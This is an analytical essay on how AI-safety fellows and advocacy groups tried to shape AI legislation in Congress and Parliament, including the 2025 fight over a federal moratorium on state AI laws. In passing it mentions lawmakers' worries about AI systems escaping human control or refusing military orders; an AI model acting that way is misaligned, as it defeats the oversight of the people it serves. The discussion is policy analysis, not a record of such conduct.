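Kiri Wagstaff had worked on machine learning and Mars rovers at NASA before joining the AAAS group. AAAS interviewed her on 15 August 2023, and she flew to Washington 15 days later to work for Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. In *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2025) says she analysed AI bills, met companies and constituents, trained colleagues to use AI, and covered space and aviation.

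Wagstaff drew up a list of ideas for AI legislation, and Kelly chose among them. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would require the Commerce Department to write a national strategy and run a campaign teaching people what AI can and cannot do. Wagstaff, who had never written a bill, drafted it from scratch. She looked for a Republican partner, preferably on the Commerce Committee. One office replied that Kelly wasn't on that committee, and another asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Kelly and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced it on 30 July 2024, eleven months after Wagstaff arrived.

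The bill died when that Congress ended. In May 2025 four senators introduced a new version, which combined it with Senators Todd Young and Brian Schatz's bill for a one-year campaign. The new version still called for a public campaign, to last five years, but dropped the national strategy and provided no money. Two months later the Commerce Committee had still not acted on it.

Wagstaff plainly changed what Kelly's office did. Her effect on the Senate is less clear, because Young and Schatz introduced their bill before Kelly introduced his. Without her, the Senate would probably still have had an AI education bill in 2025, perhaps with fewer sponsors and a shorter campaign.

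Serena Booth, a computer scientist in the same AAAS group, worked for the Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, she rejects the common belief that the US does not regulate AI. For example, a 1974 law requires lenders to explain why they refuse someone credit. Booth thinks this effectively stops them from leaving the decision to deep learning, because its results are hard to explain.

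She also found that two of the seven federal financial regulators cannot examine the technology companies that sell cloud computing and AI models to banks. One of the two is the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgages. A short change to an existing law would close the gap. Someone who works on a committee for a year has time to find such a gap, which an advocate with a general argument about AI risk is unlikely to know about.

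Neither account has much to do with human extinction. Both come from people describing their own work, but they fit the subsidy theory that outside help mostly lets an office do more of what it already wants. A fellow is a particularly generous form of that help because the office directs the fellow's work. The fellow can still somewhat influence which options the member sees, as Wagstaff did when she wrote her list.

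A fairer way to measure fellows' influence on AI bills would be to compare offices that got a fellow with offices that asked for one and didn't get one. There are enough offices without fellows to do this, since Wagstaff reports that AAAS had only 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings. Researchers cannot just count the AI bills from offices with fellows, because fellows with several offers can choose offices that already care about AI and would introduce more AI bills anyway. Even when comparing the two groups, researchers would have to allow for fellows turning down the less promising offices.

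### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. It was funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI catastrophe.

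Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Rounds, Young and Martin Heinrich for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to need a licence to build advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Fortune (2023) described the arrangement as covert influence.

Critics raised different objections. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and that licensing would protect the leading companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics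 office, thought paying through Horizon hid the source of the money.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits such as Horizon pay the salaries of people who work in Congress. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the programme had no policy goals, did not select applicants for their beliefs about AI and did not steer them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that money was a motive and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies most. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from Anthropic.

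An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document weakens the claim about selection, because it said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document said that it valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview, and the wording later disappeared from Horizon's website. A funder doesn't need to instruct fellows if applicants already agree with it. However, the Washington Examiner found that some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation.

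Secrecy is the hardest charge to sustain against Horizon, because it listed fellows and their previous jobs on its website. Politico's clearest example of concealment involved Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, rather than Horizon. Alstott circulated a licensing proposal, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND, which also had money from Open Philanthropy, said the document was not yet final. But a member of the public who meets a Horizon fellow in a Senate office may not know who pays the fellow's salary, and telling people this at meetings would deal with Skaggs's complaint.

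The offices replied that members make their own decisions. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. The public evidence is therefore not enough to determine how much the fellows influenced the text.

Zwetsloot and Levine also pointed out that other organisations pay for congressional fellows. Two months later, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that technology companies were helping to pay for AI staff through AAAS. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had given substantial support to the group of six that included Wagstaff and Booth.

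The companies had a more obvious financial interest in the result than Moskovitz did, yet Booth later recommended that another regulator get the power to examine businesses like theirs. This shows that one can't reliably infer a fellow's views from the list of donors, though one person's opinion after leaving the job doesn't show that company money is harmless.

Stretton proposed keeping fellows away from subjects in which their funders have an interest. That would usually stop AI fellows from working on AI, because the organisations willing to pay for them are mostly companies that build it and donors who worry about it. Both sides blamed the problem on Congress's shortage of technical staff. Zwetsloot said he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

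In an online discussion of the *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one effective altruist raised a different problem, citing Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Elmore had said that many effective altruist institutions avoided funding public campaigns for a pause in case they lost influence with AI companies. If she was right, the donors' closeness to the companies could restrain safety advocates as well as help them.

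The argument returned in late 2025 over exports of AI chips. The Washington Examiner reported that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority for the most advanced chips. The Senate put the measure into its version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with the measure. Many effective altruists support limits on chip sales to China, but so do many national security conservatives, so Banks had his own reasons to support them.

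By then Horizon had more money and wider political connections. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's charities, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had recruited Horizon fellows. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its many donors and its fellows came from across the political spectrum. Binghamton University told its students in *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) that Horizon was recruiting again, for placements in 2027.

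Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer in 2026 that privately funded fellowships are broadly good, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asked why Congress depends on outsiders for expertise it could hire itself. He said voters think Congress already has too many staff, and few members want to argue with them.

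## What advocates report from their meetings

Few advocates work inside a congressional office. The rest depend on meetings, which usually only the people present can describe. Advocates from three groups have published detailed accounts of their meetings. All of them hoped the meetings had worked, so it matters whether a claimed success is an action by the group (such as holding a briefing), a later change in what an office did, or a law.

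### Cold emails in the spring of 2023

In March 2023, someone who writes as Orpheus began working on policy at the Center for AI Safety. One task was to help answer a federal agency's request for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. To learn how Congress would react to the centre's ideas, Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most had never spoken to a congressional aide, and one prominent person told Orpheus not to try. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss the 50 to 70 staff meetings that followed in May and June.

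Orpheus got meetings easily by sending a short email to aides who covered technology, with a line or two about the centre and its planned comments. A surprising number replied. Most of the aides Orpheus met were legislative assistants or correspondents, and a few were legislative directors. Orpheus doubts that an email about any other subject would have drawn as many replies that spring.

They usually met in the aide's office or on Zoom. Orpheus offered to take questions first, but most aides preferred to listen. He then introduced the centre, explained that it was concerned about global security risks from advanced AI, outlined some ideas for regulation and paused. Some aides asked more about extinction. Others asked about deepfakes, or how the country could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many wanted basic facts, such as what a large language model is.

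Aides kept asking for draft legislation. Orpheus was proposing a licensing system for frontier AI but had only a paper of more than 20 pages on it. Halfway through the trip, Orpheus began carrying a one-page summary. The requests for draft legislation fit the subsidy theory, since draft text saves aides work. Orpheus also thought that having draft text made staff take a visitor more seriously.

About 10% of the offices Orpheus met said they were thinking of introducing an AI bill or helping to lead someone else's. The share in Congress as a whole was probably lower, because an office with plans had more reason to answer the email. If 20 of the 535 members' offices were planning a bill, and 30% of those replied but only 10% of the others did, Orpheus would have met about 58 offices, six of them with plans. Offices with plans would then make up about 10% of those it met but less than 4% of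 all offices.

Many aides seemed worried about extinction and were glad that somebody was working on it, but had no intention of doing so themselves. Orpheus counted only about four staffers who cared a lot about the risk and were well placed to help a bill along, or about one for every 15 meetings, and concluded that most of the trip's value came from finding them. Under the subsidy theory, an advocate would have spent the following months working with those four.

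Orpheus also warns that aides are supposed to be kind to visitors and will not tell anyone that a meeting wasted their time. Their actions are therefore better evidence of a meeting's value than their thanks. Some aides sent Orpheus work their offices were drafting, some introduced Orpheus to colleagues, and Orpheus met two members of Congress through them. But Orpheus does not report that any bill changed as a result.

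During the trip, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk, signed by leading AI scientists and company chief executives. Orpheus had helped draft it, and guessed that this had done more than a hundred times as much good as many other projects.

### The Center for AI Policy

Green-Lowe's group, the Center for AI Policy, had draft legislation, which Orpheus lacked. Four volunteers with no political experience launched the group in June 2023. It said then that it wanted to give the government a "stop button for AI", with licences for advanced systems and emergency powers to shut down development. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) turned these ideas into a full bill, and the group invited congressional offices to use any part of it.

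A year later Green-Lowe published a version meant to appeal more to Republicans, which relied more on private auditors and less on a federal bureaucracy. Under it, if a developer, the maker of an add-on and a user had all contributed to a catastrophe, a court could make any of them pay for all the harm, so a developer could not escape liability by blaming a small partner with no money. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf, and private groups could sue once they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. Officials could intervene at once if a system was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

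The bill gave staff something specific to argue about, and Green-Lowe says that neither Congress nor any other organisation had written anything as comprehensive. He does not report that any member introduced it.

By May 2025 the group had held 406 congressional meetings and 20 events, with an average staff of about six. To meet new people, it held some events as panels on subjects aides already cared about, such as AI and music or AI and education. Green-Lowe writes that the group saw most of the people responsible for AI policy in both chambers about once a quarter. But 406 meetings over 23 months is about 53 a quarter, enough to see roughly 50 people once a quarter, and Congress has 535 members' offices as well as the committees. The pace presumably rose as the group hired more staff, but most aides who covered AI can't have had a quarterly meeting for long.

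The group's best evidence of influence is that three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. As examples of such edits, Green-Lowe lists ones that would strengthen a safety office, keep safety officials financially independent, or give new powers to an agency able to use them. He describes the three members as relatively senior and influential on AI, but does not name them, because that would break Washington's norms. He also does not say how many edits the group proposed, so it is unclear how often offices accept its suggestions.

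None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe blames an unusually unproductive Congress, which is a reasonable explanation because most bills fail in any Congress. But the bills' failure also means that the edits never had to go through a markup.

Other signs of influence are weaker. The group endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. Sponsors benefit from listing supporters, so a quotation mainly shows that the office was willing to be publicly associated with the group. The group also endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican who had pledged to promote AI safety. He later wrote to AI chief executives about their voluntary security commitments, in language similar to the group's questionnaire for candidates. Several offices invited the group to suggest AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted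 fifteen.

Green-Lowe was raising money when he wrote this, and some of his claims go further than his evidence. For example, he credits the group with turning press coverage of AI safety from suspicion to earnest support, but an organisation quoted in 46 news items could hardly have done that alone.

The group needed about $1.6 million a year to keep its ten staff. In 2024 several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, but in 2025 its funding fell by more than half, and by May it had $150,000 left. The appeal did not raise enough, and the group closed later that year. It had hired quickly and lost much of its founding team early on, so funders may have had doubts about the group itself as well as about lobbying.

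Green-Lowe had warned that closing the group would damage relationships in Congress and make later advocates' work harder. Congress still became far more interested in AI in 2026. Other groups had kept meeting staff, so the 406 meetings may have helped, but there is no sign that the closure reduced Congress's interest.

### ControlAI in Washington

ControlAI began briefing Congress in mid-2025. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time workers met 18 members of Congress, and staff from more than 90 offices, according to an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. By June 2026, ControlAI reported that it had given more than 100 briefings to members and staff and had helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials.

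These figures describe the group's own activity. ControlAI's summary of its American work doesn't include a count of members of Congress who support a ban on superintelligence, although the group emphasizes such a count in Britain. Nine months may not have been long enough to win many supporters.

By September the group had moved on to legislation. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group had spent months sharing a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties. The draft would ban superintelligence and let other AI development continue. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced their own, broader bills that month. Nobody has shown that ControlAI's draft influenced them. The Standard reported in November that both bills were still in committee.

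### The British campaign

ControlAI's reputation is based mostly on its work in Britain. All 140 of its briefings were with British lawmakers or their staff, though American volunteers sometimes cite them as if they had taken place in Congress. García Martínez reports that 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Only 14 were with staff alone, so the campaign provides little evidence of whether an aide, once convinced, can convince a member.

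By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement. lgonza and a co-author put the conversion rate at about 48.5% among politicians who did not already support the campaign before a meeting. A year earlier, the rate was about one in three, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). At 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so forty or more of the 125 may have signed without a meeting or before it began. That would fit ControlAI's belief that support eventually spreads from one politician to the next.

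The statement says that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI chief executives want reducing the risk of extinction to be a global priority. It calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. Because the government had already made that promise, signing the statement was easier than endorsing a ban.

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and was able to comment on the draft. The authors disclose all this and ask for criticism, but they conclude that donors should give ControlAI more money.

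Their result depends partly on which signatories are counted, because only about 46 of the 125 sat in the House of Commons. The next table uses the assessment's figures to compare recruitment of MPs alone.

| Campaign | MPs recruited | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 1 year | 87 |
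| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |

ControlAI still did well for a group with about three people working on Parliament, no contacts there and a subject few politicians had considered. The Big Ask had a much larger staff, and the MPs who supported it signed a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. But The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI's campaign has not yet changed the law.

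ControlAI has changed what some parliamentarians do. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence, and in March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI advised on the wording, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored the amendment. In September Sobel introduced a bill written by ControlAI that would ban superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

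The government, which controls most of Parliament's time, was less receptive. It rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch", and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described Sobel's bill as unlikely to get much further without government support. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office but otherwise mostly met backbenchers and peers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

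### Volunteers and constituents

Congressional offices pressed Green-Lowe's lobbyists on which part of the public they represented. The group lost credibility when it had no good answer, so it started organising students. In February 2025, teams from 14 universities came to the Capitol to demonstrate AI risks to staff. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, spent half an hour at the exhibits. The student network grew to 25 colleges, and Green-Lowe planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn, but his group ran out of money.

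The Hindustan Times reported that in September 2026 Foster and another Democrat, Ted Lieu, met the House minority leader to discuss a new committee on AI. The students can't take much credit for that meeting, because Lieu had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began, and a member who gives half an hour to student demonstrations is probably already interested. The students' visit may still have helped their group learn who its allies were.

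ControlAI relies more on email. If all 195,000 of its messages went to Congress over about a year, each member received roughly one a day, out of more than 400 in total. In Britain, ControlAI's subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with five to ten signatures. At the same rate, the American messages would have won over 100 to 200 members of Congress, and nothing suggests that they did. The tool may also produce messages that look like the form emails aides dismiss.

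Local groups can do things that an email tool can't. ControlAI now has Citizens Chapters whose members meet in person, and Torchbearer Community trains volunteers to approach politicians. PauseAI US works through similar volunteers, but it doesn't seem to have published a count of its meetings and results, as ControlAI has. Field experiments give some reason to expect constituents to have more influence than lobbyists, especially if the constituents phone or visit. A volunteer who sees the same district staff several times a year may also still be involved after the aide who covers AI in Washington has left.

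Volunteers vary in quality. Green-Lowe found that a single university group could seem idealistic or naive, and that a coalition of 20 was harder to dismiss. Legislators also want to know what they can do. A British parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to say that they could go home fully aware of the danger and still have no idea how to help. García Martínez now mentions practical steps early in meetings. A volunteer without a bill number or a specific request would face the same complaint.

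### Whether to talk about extinction

Some advocates tell staff directly that AI could cause human extinction. Others begin with more familiar dangers, such as terrorism, cyberattacks or deepfakes. Advocates decide separately how drastic a law to ask for, since someone who warns of extinction can still ask only for audits.

Green-Lowe's group spoke openly about catastrophic risk but was cautious in what it asked for. He found that talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research led to "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". When his staff talked about mandatory audits, offices invited them back, introduced them to more senior people and asked them to edit bills. He thought an enforceable global moratorium would probably do more good than audits, but saw no way for his group to bring one about.

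García Martínez has the best evidence for plain speaking, since ControlAI's British statement used the word "extinction" and still attracted 125 signatures. She found that if she simply asserted that AI could kill everyone, a politician would ask how and have little reason to trust her answer. So she first hands over the 2023 statement that Orpheus helped write and lets the politician read the list of signatories, which includes the heads of the leading AI companies. Then she explains why the signatories are worried.

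The British results are consistent with Green-Lowe's experience, because the politicians signed a severe warning attached to a moderate request for binding regulation, which is close to what he was offering Congress. García Martínez says her team raised the case for a ban more directly once parliamentarians understood the problem. No one knows how many of the 125 would vote for a ban.

Orpheus usually mentioned loss of control as one item in a longer list of dangers, and later regretted not emphasizing it more. A review that Orpheus added afterwards gives a good reason for this regret. Washington usually responds to a dangerous new technology by trying to make sure that America develops it before an adversary can use it. That makes sense if the danger is a hostile country with better AI, but if the danger is a system that nobody can control, it makes things worse because American companies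 would hurry to build it. An aide who hears only about China and terrorism could sensibly conclude that the companies should speed up.

The same review recommends explaining the danger in terms of American interests, because officials will judge any international agreement by those interests. This advice matters especially for a group that started in Britain. Miotti now describes superintelligence as a threat to American sovereignty. García Martínez warns against changing the message to please a particular party, because politicians notice inconsistency. An advocate can follow both pieces of advice by choosing which true reasons to emphasize.

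Members of Congress have reacted to both kinds of message. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing at which a witness spoke directly about superintelligence. Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether a country could lose control of its own systems, and Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". According to an account posted by Rep. Min's office, members at a quieter gathering of lawmakers in 2026 asked about more immediate problems: federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, fake pornography, AI that might refuse military orders, and energy use.

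Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was among those who asked about energy use and the war in Iran. She also became an original sponsor of the House bill to ban superintelligence. So the concerns a member mentions first don't show which larger risks the member is willing to act on, and an advocate who is asked about data centres still has reason to raise them.

The departing Anthropic researcher's warning in September 2026 was as plain as any advocate's, and it got a mixed response. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the subject "scary stuff" on television. But the bill he hoped to advance with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, targeted nuclear and biological attacks that AI might make easier. Cruz also shared posts suggesting that the researcher might have coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes. The researcher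 said the decision to leave was entirely personal.

Green-Lowe's account of blank stares may be out of date, because he wrote it in May 2025, before the incidents of 2026 and before ControlAI had done much in Washington. ControlAI could check by randomly choosing how to open its first meeting with each office and recording which offices agree to a follow-up. With 90 offices, it could reliably detect only a difference in follow-up rates of nearly 30 percentage points or more, but the difference might be that large if one opening ends meetings early.

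### Meetings, office decisions and laws

| Campaign | What the group did | What offices or politicians did | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orpheus, 2023 | 50 to 70 staff meetings | Some shared drafts or made introductions, and about four staffers became likely allies | None reported |
| Center for AI Policy, 2023–2025 | 406 meetings, 20 events, two versions of a model bill | Three offices accepted edits, and three quoted the group in press releases | None of the edited bills passed |
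| ControlAI in the US, from mid-2025 | More than 100 briefings, over 195,000 messages, a draft bill | No count of supporters published | None |
| ControlAI in Britain, from late 2024 | More than 160 meetings | 125 politicians signed a statement, 11 MPs sponsored an amendment, and one introduced ControlAI's bill | None |

The offices that welcome advocates may not be the ones that decide what becomes law. Orpheus describes no meetings with committee counsels and mostly saw junior aides, who have more time for visitors. Green-Lowe's staff met committee counsels repeatedly, which is one reason to take his three accepted edits seriously. An advocate may also benefit from befriending offices before they gain power, without persuading anyone new, since Democratic offices that had little say over the agenda in 2025 will control committees from January 2027.

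None of the campaigns had a comparison group. The Center for AI Policy did not leave a set of similar offices uncontacted, and an office that accepted its edit might have fixed the same problem anyway after a call from a think tank. Orpheus arrived when ChatGPT had just made congressional offices curious about AI. ControlAI's American campaign overlapped with the incidents of summer 2026, and García Martínez acknowledges that events helped her in Britain too.

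Green-Lowe wanted donations, and the assessment of ControlAI recommends giving it money. Orpheus had less to gain, and admits that the paper was too long, that there was no draft bill and that there were few real allies. These admissions make the rest of the account easier to believe. But all of these people chose to publish, and advocates whose meetings achieved nothing have less reason to write about those meetings.

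A group could keep a more convincing record with little extra work. Before each meeting, it could write down what the office already planned to do about AI. Afterwards, it could log every edit it suggested, including those the office ignored. Since advocates can't name the offices publicly, a donor could pay an independent researcher to interview the aides in confidence and ask what they would have done without the visit. Aides might still be polite about the advocate, but they would have less reason to be if the advocate never saw their answers.

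## What outside groups changed in federal AI bills from 2023 to 2025

Advocates can rarely show what an office would have done without their visit. A bill's history sometimes gives better evidence, because Congress publishes successive versions of the text and many people who want changes ask for them in public. In a method political scientists call process tracing, a researcher dates each change in the bill, lists who asked for it and when, and then looks for evidence that fits one explanation but not its rivals.

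Dates mostly help rule out explanations. A letter sent after a change cannot have caused it, and pressure that a senator has resisted for weeks does not by itself explain why the senator gives in overnight.

A bill's wording can be stronger evidence that an office used a safety group's draft, but only if the wording is unusual. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the office used the draft. The bill requires audits, which many people had suggested. If that would happen 60% of the time with the draft and 40% of the time without it, the chance rises only to 60%. But if the bill contains the group's own unusual definition of an audit, which would appear 60% of the time with the draft and 3% of the time without it, the chance rises to 95%.

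Tracing changes in a bill to outside groups works badly when the important conversations are private. For example, nobody can check the three edits that offices accepted from the Center for AI Policy, because the group did not name the bills. People also exaggerate their own role in a victory, so their testimony is more credible when they credit someone else.

### Forums and frameworks in 2023 and 2024

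In late 2023 Chuck Schumer and three other senators held nine private "AI Insight Forums" for their colleagues, with more than 150 guests. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. Guests at a later forum on catastrophic risk included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left most questions of regulation to the committees. Congress did not provide the money or pass safety rules, so neither the companies nor the safety researchers got much from the forums.

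Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal made a more specific proposal in September 2023. Under their framework, an independent body would license developers of the most advanced models. Altman, whose company such a body would have regulated, had recommended a licensing agency at their hearing that May, and Orpheus was proposing licensing to congressional staff at about the same time. Judging by the dates, the idea could have come from at least two outside sources. The two senators did not turn the framework into a licensing bill in that Congress.

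Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King came closest to what the safety groups wanted. In April 2024 they published a framework that dealt only with extreme risks, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. That December they introduced a bill based on the framework that would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. Romney was about to retire, and the bill died when the Congress ended two weeks later. National security experts shared these worries about weapons, so the bill's subject is weak evidence that safety groups prompted it.

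*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analysed 150 AI bills from the same Congress and drew on interviews with people in industry and on Capitol Hill. It found that a few large companies dominated the discussion, while smaller ones felt ill-prepared and stayed out. The head of one AI company said in an interview that even a tiny nonprofit should be included if it has researched a specific risk. Few of the 150 bills got far. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), most successful federal AI lawmaking since ChatGPT's release has happened through the annual defence bill.

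### A ban on state AI laws

The proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws is much easier to trace because the fight was public and reporters covered its end almost hour by hour.

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea of a moratorium on state AI regulation to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon. In May 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" in which states would not regulate AI. Early in 2025 OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz asked the Trump administration for a federal law to override state ones. The trade group TechNet asked for a moratorium only on state laws about developing frontier models, to last until national standards existed.

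The House version went further, blocking states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years without putting federal rules in their place. The House passed it by a single vote in May, as part of President Trump's budget bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the provision was there and would have voted no if she had.

Ted Cruz had to rewrite the ban in the Senate because Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. Under the Byrd Rule, every provision in such a bill must directly affect the budget, so Cruz turned the ban into a condition of funding. A state that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, approved this on 21 June but reopened the question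 five days later. Cruz then made clear that a state would risk its share of an older $42.5 billion broadband programme only if it took some of the new money.

The Senate's rules adequately explain these large changes. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had publicly complained about the threat to the broadband money, so she may have influenced the second change. Outside groups had raised the same concern, but there is no sign that the change depended on them.

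### Who lobbied, and with what

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz wanted the moratorium most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Companies mostly left the lobbying to trade associations, such as the Chamber of Commerce, which argued that fifty sets of rules would confuse businesses. American Edge, a group that received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, bought at least $1 million of advertising. The American Innovators Network met with Senate offices and organised calls and texts. Cruz's staff used the endorsements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, which quotes manufacturers, retailers and anti-tax groups. Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagreed with the rest of the industry and called the moratorium too blunt.

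The moratorium's opponents were more varied. Among them, the legal blog Inside Privacy counted 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said the moratorium would undo child protection measures her legislature had just passed. Unions, songwriters, children's groups and the conservative Heritage Foundation also objected.

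AI safety groups worked alongside them. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was lobbying members of Congress, and that the Alliance for Secure AI was preparing advertisements for conservative audiences in Washington about AI "going rogue". MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption* reports that ARI and two consumer groups collected 25,000 petition signatures in two weeks. Encode AI (2025) said that it and three child and youth groups had led a coalition of more than 140 organisations. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group, also said it had led a coalition of more than 140, and that its campaigns had prompted over 100,000 people to contact Congress.

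All 47 Democrats were likely to vote to remove the moratorium, so its opponents needed four Republicans. The Republican critics had reasons of their own:

- Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect the ELVIS Act, her state's law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices, and state laws on children's safety online.
- Josh Hawley of Missouri objected to special treatment for large technology companies.
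- Rick Scott of Florida thought states should be free to innovate.
- Ron Johnson of Wisconsin told Bloomberg that ten years "might be a little long".

These reasons have little to do with losing control of AI. Greene sounded more like a safety advocate than the others when she wrote that she would not vote for "skynet and the rise of the machines", but she had no vote in the Senate.

### The deal and its collapse

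On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. The moratorium would last five years, and it would exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. She also hoped that Cruz would help her pass the Kids Online Safety Act, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

That night two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI found that the new text exempted these laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (Arnold and Bullock, 2025, *The AI Moratorium*). The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so AI companies bear nearly all of its burden. A comma before the phrase suggested that the condition applied to every kind of law on the list. The compromise would therefore probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz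 AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the exemptions as useful clarifications, but even on that reading companies could have taken the question to court.

The conservative activists Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a popular show called *War Room*, and Mike Davis, a lawyer, also attacked the deal. The times below come mainly from Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*.

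| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday, 9.55 pm | Arnold and Bullock publish their analysis |
| Monday, 8 am | Davis telephones Bannon, calls the compromise worse than the original and asks for an hour of his show |
| Monday morning | Bannon speaks to Blackburn and promises that his audience will support her |
| During Monday | More than 130 organisations object to the new text, and Cantwell and Senator Ed Markey file an amendment to remove the moratorium |
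| About 6 pm | Bannon announces that Blackburn has changed her mind |
| 8 pm | Blackburn confirms it |
| 9 pm | Blackburn files her own amendment to remove the moratorium, with Cantwell as cosponsor |
| Tuesday, after 4 am | The Senate adopts it by 99 votes to 1 |

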